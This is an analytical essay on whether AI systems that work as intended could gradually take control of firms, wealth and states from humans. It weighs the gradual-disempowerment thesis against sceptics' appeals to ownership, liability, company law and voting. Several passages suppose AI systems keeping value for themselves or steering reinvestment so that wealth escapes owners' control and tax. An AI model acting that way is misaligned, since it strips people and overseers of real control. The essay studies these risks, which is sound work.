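# Would property rights, law and democratic backlash stop control passing from humans to AI systems that work as intended?

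## How humans could lose control of AI that works, and why sceptics doubt it

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small advances in AI, without a machine revolt. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors introduced the term in a January 2025 paper, a later version of which appeared as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe people and organisations handing over work and decisions because AI does them well, until humans decide very little. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a sudden seizure of power. Sceptics doubt that humans would lose control gradually, because people own the AI, courts can hold someone responsible for what it does, and regulators can require a human to sign off. If these controls prove too weak,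 they argue, voters can elect a government that will strengthen them.

The dispute is about structural control transfer, in which effective control passes from humans to AI systems through ordinary, successful use. The systems do their jobs, their users are pleased with them, and nobody means any harm. This process differs from more familiar dangers: misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developer or user does not want; misuse, in which a person turns a working system to a harmful end, such as a coup; and malfunction, in which a system fails at its task.

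Suppose a company makes industrial pumps and has a board, some shareholders and a purchasing department of twelve. The department starts using an AI system that compares suppliers and places orders, and costs fall. For the first year the buyers check every order, then only the large ones, and after that the company sees no reason to employ twelve buyers. Next the company has the system do its hiring. The recruits stay longer and do better than the ones the managers used to pick, so the managers stop interviewing. A few years later the board asks the system which product lines to close and where to build the next plant. Its advice is good, and directors notice that colleagues who overrule it tend to regret it. By now the board approves each plan in a forty-minute meeting, and nobody in the room could explain why the company buys its castings from one foundry rather than another.

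Nothing has gone wrong, and the shareholders are richer for it. The directors still have formal control, the legal right to decide, which an owner, an official or a voter can also have. But they have lost much of their effective control, the practical ability to understand, change or stop what a system does. They lost the ability to understand it first. They can still change its decisions, for instance by instructing it to prefer domestic suppliers, but they have to rely on the system itself to estimate the cost. They can also switch it off, but the company would then ship no pumps, because the people who knew how to buy castings have left. And if rivals have delegated the same decisions, the company would lose customers during a slow return to human judgement.

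### Kings, customs and the size of the loss

Kulveit thinks a formal right can survive for a long time as an empty title. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical post by Tom Davidson, a researcher who regards human power grabs and power-seeking AI as the larger dangers, he gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in what customs were charged and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect customs in the king's name, but he now has hardly any say in what is charged or how the money is spent. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet an enormous new source of wealth grew up mostly without them.

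A commenter under Davidson's post objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The objection seems right. The history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight, which structural control transfer requires.

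Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, humans stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from all of it to one per cent, humans would be ten times richer, but something else would control the other ninety-nine per cent. In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute if whatever controls the other ninety-nine per cent outbids people for the land and energy they need to grow food.

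### The six claims

Kulveit and co-authors build their thesis from six claims. In paraphrase:

1. Large social systems such as states and markets currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them on that course: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
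3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both influences weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and together, humans will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

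The second claim matters most to the argument. Besides voting and buying things, people have influence because organisations need their work. This influence is easier to miss because no one has ever seen a large society without it. The twelve buyers at the pump company could refuse to deal with a foundry that mistreated its workers, tell a newspaper about it, or quit, and the company had to keep them reasonably content because it could not run without them. They had this influence without any law granting it or any vote measuring it. It ended when they left, and the company's accounts would show only a saving. Kulveit and co-authors apply the same reasoning on a larger scale, including to states that need citizens to work and pay taxes.

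Davidson is a critic of this argument but accepts much of it. He calls it a great point that cultures have so far had to keep humans economically productive, and therefore alive, and will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete. He also agrees that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose work they do not need. He disagrees with the fourth claim. He asks what would give anyone a strong incentive to stop producing food, for example, or to pollute on a ruinous scale, and he finds the pressures unconvincing when he tries to think of examples. He also disagrees with the sixth claim, because he sees no reason why the people at the top would lose their power along with everyone else.

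### The sceptical argument

Several people hold parts of the sceptical case. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Humans own the AI systems and the capital that the systems work with.
2. When a system causes harm, some person or company is answerable in law.
3. The law can require a person to make, review or be able to override a decision.
4. Voters can change the rules if the existing ones prove too weak.
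5. Therefore humans will stop the drift before it becomes irreversible.

Davidson is the clearest defender of the first premise. In his scenario, human wages disappear. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. He also doubts that competition would ever push owners to let AI hold wealth in its own name, because owners, like the pump company's shareholders, can let a system make as much money as possible without ever checking on it and still own the proceeds.

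The second premise is not in his post, but it reflects current law. AI systems lack legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. A claimant therefore has to find a human or a company to sue.

Davidson only partly supports the third premise. He thinks governments can regulate companies, and that having few leading AI companies makes this easier. But he sees little merit in keeping humans in the decisions for its own sake. If AI is well aligned, he argues, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, and he compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old with large decisions to make. Legislators and regulators rely on the third premise when they write human oversight requirements, the legal rules that put a person into an automated decision.

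The fourth premise has support from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for depicting a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their course. He expects major social conflict, and futures that may branch, reverse or jump. This makes a smooth decline implausible, but he does not claim that the people who resist will win or that they will target the right problem.

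Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Each premise describes something that people own or are able to do, but the conclusion is that they will do it, and soon enough. The sceptic also has to assume that the harm becomes visible while people can still act on it, and that the correction lag, the time from the first visible harm to the moment a remedy changes behaviour, is shorter than the time from that first harm to the point of no return. Davidson comes close to saying this. He writes that a coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond once the danger is plain, whereas gradual disempowerment is slow enough for people to study it as it happens and respond with AI's help. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. The pump company suggests one difficulty with this argument, because it never produced a harm that anybody would have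 reported.

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved technical alignment, but he guesses that these are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no absolute probability, and he describes the post as rough notes after a couple of days' thought. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by contrast, treats the handover of power to AI as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic happens first, even if the AI is aligned to its user and its maker, and considers long-term human survival afterwards unlikely. Neither estimate is based on a model or a data set.

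The two camps disagree partly over what "alignment" means. Davidson generally thinks that the convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. Kulveit answered that this depends on the definition of "aligned". If an aligned system is one that brings about what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, disempowerment requires misalignment almost by definition. But disempowerment can happen with aligned systems if "aligned" means doing what the developer wants and approves, and settling conflicts among those wants tolerably well. The pump company's software is aligned in this second sense, as are AI systems that "work as intended" in the ordinary meaning. Davidson replied that even in this second sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

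He tried to argue the other side. In his strongest scenario in which alignment is solved, companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, governments prefer systems that flatter their motives, and so no adviser warns anyone as the catastrophe approaches. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that it posed a large threat, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it and the companies' own staff would want honest answers.

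### Which humans stay in charge

Davidson's hardest question for the other side is how, concretely, the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control if each had a truthful and superhumanly capable assistant to warn them. These few dozen people deal with one another repeatedly, so they ought to be able to cooperate. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that they might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI takes over afterwards, and that they might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Kulveit argued that the person nominally at the top of a state or a large corporation often serves the institution more than they control it, and that an AI system aligned to the institution would also serve the institution.

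Even if Davidson is right about these few dozen, his argument supports only the conclusion that some owners and officials would stay in charge, not that voters or people in general would keep a say. He acknowledges this, writing that economic forces point strongly towards a concentration of wealth. He finds the thesis much more convincing when he imagines most people losing power while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. His tenfold discount applies to the case in which everyone loses power, so it should give very little reassurance to people who neither own capital nor run a government.

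The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes disenfranchisement from incapacitation. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but the terms also apply to AI that works as intended. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world ruled by one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be making those decisions. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to get food and shelter, form social connections and build a decent life. So nearly everyone could lose the means to live well without humanity being disenfranchised.

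The safeguards in the sceptical argument protect different people. Property rights protect the pump company's shareholders, but the twelve buyers may never have owned a share. Liability lets an injured customer claim money but gives them no say in where the next plant goes. An oversight requirement gives a person a role in the decision, but that person quite likely works for the company. The vote protects the most people, though only within a country's borders. Davidson names the United States and China as the dominant powers in AI, and most of the world's people have no vote that could change the law in either. Safeguards can also conflict. A government that takes half the income from capital in tax to support people without wages is protecting voters at the owners' expense. If no government can tax or seize the owners' wealth, they may keep their own control while everybody else depends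 on their goodwill.

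## Whether human owners would keep the wealth that AI produces

When the pump company stopped paying twelve buyers, the money went to its shareholders. The sceptic expects the same to happen across the whole economy. In the sceptic's view, an AI system is capital, like a lathe or a lorry, so its earnings go to its human owners, and governments can tax those earnings to support everyone else.

An investor would not have to guess which companies will win, because an index fund buys a small piece of every company on a list, and its holders gain when the list as a whole gains. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about inequality after the arrival of superhuman AI, favors index funds over picking AI stocks because the possible gain is so large that it would be silly to risk missing it by choosing the wrong companies. The post responds to an argument that shares of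 wealth would freeze because everyone would have equally good AI advice and earn the same return. A freeze would be bleak for the poor, but humanity as a whole would have lost nothing to AI. The blogger also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the fortunes away rather than tolerate immortal plutocrats who do not work.

### What changes when capital no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has always needed workers. When the rich accumulate hammers, for example, each hammer earns less because a worker can use only so many, and workers' wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found,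 at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

Full automation would remove this brake. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots need no workers to operate them, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent. Incomes would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. Incomes after automation could be more unequal than wealth is now, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth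 in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to a robot economy. Company shares do contribute, and their Gini coefficient is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an illustrative figure for income after automation. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would settle at that level only if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. But rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, and they can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, so the gap would keep widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or their heirs,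 and specifically to those who saved the most and invested for the very long run.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital. They think a democracy could justify such a tax more easily than today, because it would no longer need to reward hard work, but would find it harder to collect, because capital could shift abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want the tax to be global, though they admit that this is a tenuous hope. Land cannot be moved abroad, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income,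 so a tax on them could raise no more than that.

### Who owns the AI companies now

If the future belongs to whoever is richest at the transition, it matters who owns AI companies now. The fullest ownership record so far is for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion, and it had invested about $18 billion. These shares give Amazon and Google a claim on the profits but no vote. The seven founders kept control. Going by the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also has around 240 million shares and options, worth roughly $20 billion on paper.

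Before Anthropic's listing, ordinary savers whose pension funds tracked the American stock market already owned a small part of the company through Amazon and Google's parent company. They can now buy its shares directly, but only after its value has reached about $1.5 trillion. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had reportedly invested $1 billion since 2023 and held a stake worth more than $14 billion by the time of the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Trammell and Patel describe the same pattern across the American economy, where private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

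OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn and was to give everything above the cap to its non-profit parent, which would have worked like a very high tax on AI profits. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that a restructuring in October 2025 abolished the cap and gave the non-profit a 26 per cent stake instead. If AI came to earn most of the world's income, the old arrangement would have sent nearly all of OpenAI's part of it to the non-profit, while the new one would send about a quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the non-profit's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Its grants that year were some $41 million, or about 0.025 per cent of the holding's value. So far, this makes it the kind of slow-spending foundation that Trammell and Patel expect to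 hold a growing share of all wealth.

Share ownership in general is highly concentrated among American households. *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending* (McGeever) uses Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 to show that the richest tenth of households own more than 87 per cent of all equities, and the richest hundredth more than half. The poorest half own 0.6 per cent, according to Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, a promotional article that relays Federal Reserve data. The boom has so far favoured people who were already well off. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber 2026) reports that the median net worth of the richest tenth of American families rose by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the youngest families grew poorer. Although humans own the AI today, most people own almost none of it. An index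 fund can keep its holders from falling behind other investors, but it doesn't help people who have no savings to invest.

### New kinds of capital, and the fate of the landowners

These owners are all people or institutions that people run. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper objected that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. The objection rests on an argument that Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made in May 2024. Millidge expects the human share to shrink even if people own everything at the start of the transition and the transition is entirely peaceful.

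Millidge's example is the landed aristocracy, which Duvenaud also used. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways were new kinds of capital that earned more than land and could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who had owned large estates for centuries. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps computing power, AI systems or things that nobody can yet name. The people who own most capital today might own little of these new kinds, and they might hesitate to switch because the new assets are hard to understand.

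Millidge argues that nobody can buy a bit of everything, which would be the obvious way for human owners to keep their share of the wealth. An index fund tracks today's large companies, but in a period of rapid change most of the growth comes from firms not yet in the index. Even a professional investor cannot buy a stake in every start-up in Silicon Valley, and some of the best new firms hardly need investors. Many early industrialists, for example, borrowed enough for one mill and paid for the next out of its profits.

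That last point fits badly with today's AI companies, which badly need money from people who already have it. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it buys. A company with bills like these has to sell large parts of itself to existing owners of capital, and two of the biggest incumbents in the world now own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Perhaps later firms, staffed by cheap AI, will be able to start with very little.

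Davidson also answered that people can have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for clients today. A commenter on his post pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. A further reply was that the rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly as they shut out people. This seems right, so Millidge's first two objections show only that many human owners would miss out on the gains, since the investors who do get in would still be human.

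The British aristocracy also declined more slowly than the comparison suggests, and new technology caused much of the decline but not all of it. Some landowners profited from industrialisation. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his estate to Manchester, and families who owned land where cities spread grew enormously rich. Landowners still made up a large part of Britain's very rich in the 1870s, a century after the first factories. After that, steamships and railways brought cheap grain from North America, which pulled down farm rents. Governments taxed inheritances more heavily from 1894, and many families sold their land after the First World War. Until 1882, family settlements had also prevented many heirs from selling land to invest in something better.

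In the discussion of Millidge's argument, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the surviving families and leaves out the many that revolutions and land reforms ruined. Both can be true. Landowners as a class lost most of their share of a growing economy, though Millidge himself notes that many of their descendants live better than their ancestors did. Their history is a strong precedent for this kind of relative disempowerment.

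The decline of the landed aristocracy is a weaker precedent for humans losing the economy to AI, because the landowners lost ground to people who could own what they built. Early factory owners kept their profits because the law recognised the profits as theirs and they wanted to keep them. Another reader suggested a better comparison for people whose AI systems really do serve them. In that version of the industrial revolution, aristocrats held a certain percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats might well have kept their place.

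### How wealth could leak to AI systems

Millidge's third objection is that AI systems could acquire wealth of their own through value leakage, in which they end up holding part of the return on human-owned capital.

Suppose a woman owns a data centre and rents it to an AI system that runs a business. The system could make $130 from an hour of computing, but she cannot know this because the business is new and her tenant understands it better than she does. She charges the market rate of $100, and the tenant keeps $30, which it can use to rent more computing or eventually buy some. To prevent this, she would have to charge every tenant exactly the most it could pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Millidge argues that feudal landlords came close because a field's yield was well known and varied little, so they could set the rent to take nearly all of it. They could not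 do this to factory owners, who knew much better than they did what a site was worth. In a fast-changing AI economy, owners would know even less, and tenants would keep some of the value even if the owners acted together as a monopoly.

Davidson's argument about wages implies that competing copies of the same system would bid up the rent until little of the $30 is left. A participant in the discussion replied that the same argument would prove that no company can ever grow, because competition should push revenue down to cost. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, and economies of scale then protect their lead. Davidson accepted that competition would probably not eliminate the whole surplus, but thought it might come close.

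The $30 is a leak only if the AI system can keep it, either in law or in fact. If the tenant is a company with human shareholders, the money belongs to them, so it has passed from one person to others and human wealth has not fallen. AI systems hold no wealth in law today because they lack legal personhood. Millidge's reasoning starts from a world of independent AI agents. He sees little direct economic incentive to build such agents, but he fears that mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy could produce them anyway, and he wants governments to prevent this.

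AI systems could more easily control wealth than legally own it. Suppose the pump company's system advises the board each year to keep the profits in the business, and the board always agrees because the advice has always been profitable. The system decides how to use the money, putting it into more computing power, more suppliers run by similar systems, and a reserve against bad years. Shareholders legally own it all and could demand a dividend, but owners often have little control over managers who know the business better. If shareholders never receive a dividend, the money serves the system's plans and their legal ownership is worth very little. One participant suggested that AI systems could in this way blur the line between investing for their owners and consuming for themselves. Davidson considered this a distinctive way to shift an economy towards what AI systems prefer, and one that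 would escape tax.

A leak of this second kind would not show up in ownership statistics, because share registers would still list humans as the owners of every share.

### How fast the human share would fall

Millidge's fourth objection is that even small losses of share compound. If one per cent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the old owners start every round with a smaller share of the whole than they had in the last. Fast growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share falls faster.

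A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose all wealth earns a return r each year, and a fraction L of the return on human wealth leaks to AI systems. Human wealth then grows at (1 − L)r. Total wealth grows at r, since the leak moves money without destroying any. If people own everything at the start, their share after t years is

human share = exp(−L r t)

and it halves every ln 2 / (L r) years. With a leak of 1 per cent and a return of 5 per cent, halving takes about 1,390 years. With a leak of 10 per cent and a return of 30 per cent, it takes about 23.

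People also eat, travel and build houses. Let them spend a fraction c of their wealth each year, while AI systems reinvest everything they have. If s is the human share, it now changes at the rate

ds/dt = −s [L r + c(1 − s)]

and the time until it first falls to a half is ln(2 + c/(L r)) / (L r + c). The table gives the results for spending of 3 per cent a year.

| Leak (L) | Return (r) | Years to halve, no spending | Years to halve, 3% spending |
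|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1,390 | 135 |
| 10% | 5% | 139 | 59 |
| 1% | 30% | 231 | 75 |
| 10% | 30% | 23 | 18 |

In the slowest case, human spending cuts the time to a tenth. Spending would have no effect without a leak, because people would then hold all the wealth. But once AI systems have a little, it grows at the full rate while human wealth grows more slowly, so the AI share keeps rising. Under the rule that Trammell and Patel apply to heirs, the most patient investors end up with everything. They consider only humans and their trusts and foundations, but an AI system with savings of its own could be more patient than any of these. AI systems would have to spend something too, and only the difference between their spending and ours counts, so the shift would be slower than calculated. It would be faster if AI systems also earned higher returns than people do, because that difference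 would act just like extra human spending.

If people spend nothing, a leak of L halves the human share each time total wealth grows by a factor of 2^(1/L), whatever the rate of return. At a leak of 10 per cent that factor is about a thousand, so people whose share has fallen to half are still about five hundred times richer than at the start. At 1 per cent the factor is about 10^30, and the economy would surely reach physical limits first. Millidge's one per cent is therefore a problem only because people spend. He believes that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. A leak of 50 per cent would halve the human share every time wealth quadrupled, which takes under five years at a return of 30 per cent. But the gains that escape today's incumbents go to human founders and workers, so they are not evidence of how much would leak to AI. The forecast depends on L, which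 nobody has measured.

A tax on AI-held wealth would matter more than any of this. Suppose governments take a fraction T of the return on that wealth and give it to people. If people spent nothing, their share of all wealth would settle at T/(T + L), where L is the leak, instead of falling towards zero. With a leak of 10 per cent and the 50 per cent tax Davidson has in mind, they would keep 83 per cent permanently. Spending of 3 per cent a year, with a return of 30 per cent, would lower this only to 81 per cent. Even a 10 per cent tax would leave people with half if they spent nothing.

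On these numbers the sceptic has the much stronger argument, as long as the tax reaches the wealth. It may not, because owners can move their money, as Trammell and Patel's investor does within a year. The tax may also miss wealth controlled by an AI system like the pump company's. That system holds nothing in its own name, and a tax inspector checking the accounts would find a firm with human shareholders that reinvests its profits, as many firms do.

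## Whether owning an AI-run firm means directing it

If the pump company's shareholders wanted its profits paid out, they could not directly tell the AI system to stop reinvesting them. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the managers, and the managers set the system's goals and how much it may spend without approval. Only the board can declare a dividend, so if the directors refuse, the shareholders have to replace them.

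Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, holders of a majority of shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. But a company may divide its directors into three groups whose terms end in successive years. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, which usually means serious misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. On such a board of nine, three seats come up at each annual meeting, so replacing a majority takes two meetings. The new directors must then instruct the managers, who have to work out which change to the AI system's goals will produce what the shareholders wanted.

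### What company law reserves for people

Delaware law requires a company's board to manage the company or direct those who do. Every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being, but a board needs only one director. The rules on officers, such as the chief executive, do not require them to be human, though a company would probably find it simpler to appoint a human who signs whatever the system proposes. A charter can also give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". Because this provision omits the word "natural", another company could perhaps hold those powers.

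Directors do not have to meet, either. They can act by unanimous written or electronic consent, given up to 60 days ahead and taking effect when a specified event occurs. The pump company's board could approve buying a foundry if the price falls below a certain level within 60 days, and leave the system to monitor the price. Any director could still withdraw consent before it takes effect.

The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) explains that directors can rely on outside experts too, if they do so in good faith, they believe the advice falls within the expert's competence, and the expert was chosen with reasonable care. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a person. A board that took a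 plan straight from the system might therefore lose this protection, but could probably regain it by having the finance director present the plan as her own report, even if she could not have written it herself.

Directors cannot ignore the company altogether. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists failure of oversight among the breaches that directors commit in bad faith. Under the rule that grew out of the leading case, a 1996 decision about the health-care company Caremark, directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a way of learning about problems, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, over claims that the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. A board that studied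 a monthly report from its AI system would very probably meet this standard, even if no director could tell whether the report was right. The pump company's shareholders also have no comparable harm to cite in a lawsuit, since they have only become richer.

### Whether self-interest is enough

The sceptic can answer that owners do not need a legal duty to guard their own power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, the online post presenting the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, he wrote, so they will vote against arrangements that would remove it. They don't need to coordinate, because each is protecting their own power.

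Greenblatt assumes that engineers have learned to align an AI system with an individual person. An owner could then ask the system how a proposed change would affect her position, and choose something else if it predicted that humans would lose control. He thinks almost nobody running an organisation would make the "crazily disempowering move" of handing it to an AI system that served the organisation's mission instead of its leaders. If a few organisations did so anyway, the rest of the world could use the courts against them.

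He thinks handing decisions to AI is fine, and that what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. By that standard, the pump company's forty-minute board meeting is harmless as long as the shareholders can get their money out. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, added that there is no massive gap today between what shareholders want and what companies do, and that people happily buy shares. He asked how, concretely, shareholders would lose their purchasing power. It is a good question, since millions of people already live partly on the profits of companies whose directors they could not name.

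David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to Greenblatt with a thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans stay in charge. Krueger predicted that the first team would survive but that its humans would no longer be in power. Greenblatt answered that the second team's AI could seek power in exactly the same way and defer to its humans only about how to use the resources in the long run. Keeping the humans alive would take very few resources, so the team would lose almost nothing. He also asked why only one team could survive.

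Krueger and Greenblatt disagree about how much human control costs, and for how long. Krueger expects AI systems to simulate in seconds a meeting that would take humans hours or weeks, so he thinks a company that waited for its humans would not survive. He also expects that checking whether a system deserves trust will stay expensive even if the system is aligned, which gives an advantage to firms that skip the checks. Greenblatt thinks a one-time cost could get people most of the way to keeping control. He is probably right that the cost is low if humans keep only a final claim on the profits. But that claim is worth much less if the owners cannot tell when the company could be paying them more, a problem shareholders had long before AI.

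### Owners who do not control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers. Each company's shares were spread among so many people that no one owned enough to direct it. An investor who owns a ten-thousandth of a company gains $100 by preventing a $1 million mistake, but finding the mistake would take far more than $100 worth of her time.

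Millidge's fifth objection extends this argument to AI. Managers work full time on one company, while an investor with an index fund owns pieces of hundreds and cannot see how any of them is run. He believes shareholders can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would know more than human ones, work faster, coordinate more easily with each other, and often run businesses in new industries that investors barely understood. Humans' loss of control could therefore become irreversible while they still owned most of the economy.

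But the managers whom Berle and Means described had interests of their own, such as higher pay or a bigger company to run. An AI system that works as intended might have none. AI could also make a company's accounts easy enough to read that the investor would find it worth doing to save her $100. Raymond Douglas, another co-author of the paper, said he was unsure whether AI would be easier or harder to oversee than today's firms. He added that he has very little sense of what the companies in his portfolio are doing, and that many chief executives seem not to understand most of what happens in their own companies.

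Kulveit replied to Greenblatt, as he did to Davidson, that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. This can happen even when managers aren't selfish. Leaders get status, money and part of the power in return, and most don't notice that they are serving the institution.

He also doubted that a loyal adviser would help much. It might warn its user that humans were losing control, then refuse to explain how to destabilise the government because that would be illegal. This objection is weaker for companies, because shareholders can lawfully vote out a board. Some investors can influence a board with much less than a majority. *Disproportionate Influence*, a law review article, treats activist shareholders with small stakes as a power that boards sometimes need to defend themselves against. Greenblatt's argument works best for owners like these, or for founders who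 control their companies. Most savers who own shares through a fund can't use an adviser this way, because the fund's manager casts the votes.

### Who casts the votes

Early English corporations made shareholders vote in person because people thought the right to vote was too personal to delegate, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Delegation is now normal. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) starts its history of the practice with a 1988 letter in which the Labor Department treated voting as part of managing pension money. Investment managers gradually came to promise that they would vote every share, and many outsourced the work to proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote and can also handle the voting itself. Brian Daly, who runs the division that supervises investment managers at the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),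 dislikes the advisers' influence, but his history shows that investors had delegated many of these decisions well before they could delegate them to AI.

JPMorgan's asset-management business replaced its proxy advisers in January 2026 with an AI platform called Proxy IQ, which will help it manage votes at more than 3,000 annual company meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. The tool will be part of an investment platform with over $3 trillion under management, Banking Dive reports. JPMorgan's portfolio managers still decide how to vote, using the tool's analysis as a guide, as The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* explains. Wells Fargo has also begun to use AI to guide its votes, according to EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*. In the speech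 that contained his history, Daly gave his own, non-binding opinion that investment managers should be encouraged to use AI for proxy votes, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, as NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* reports.

These reports show what the tools do, but how often portfolio managers vote against the analysis, and how those votes turn out, would be a better test of control. An older study of hiring suggests that people might stop overruling a machine because they get worse results when they do. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), followed 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations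 ended up with workers who left sooner. The test was far simpler than a modern AI system, and it is harder to judge whether a strategy was good than whether a worker stayed. Still, the pump company's managers stopped interviewing for the same reason, without being ordered to.

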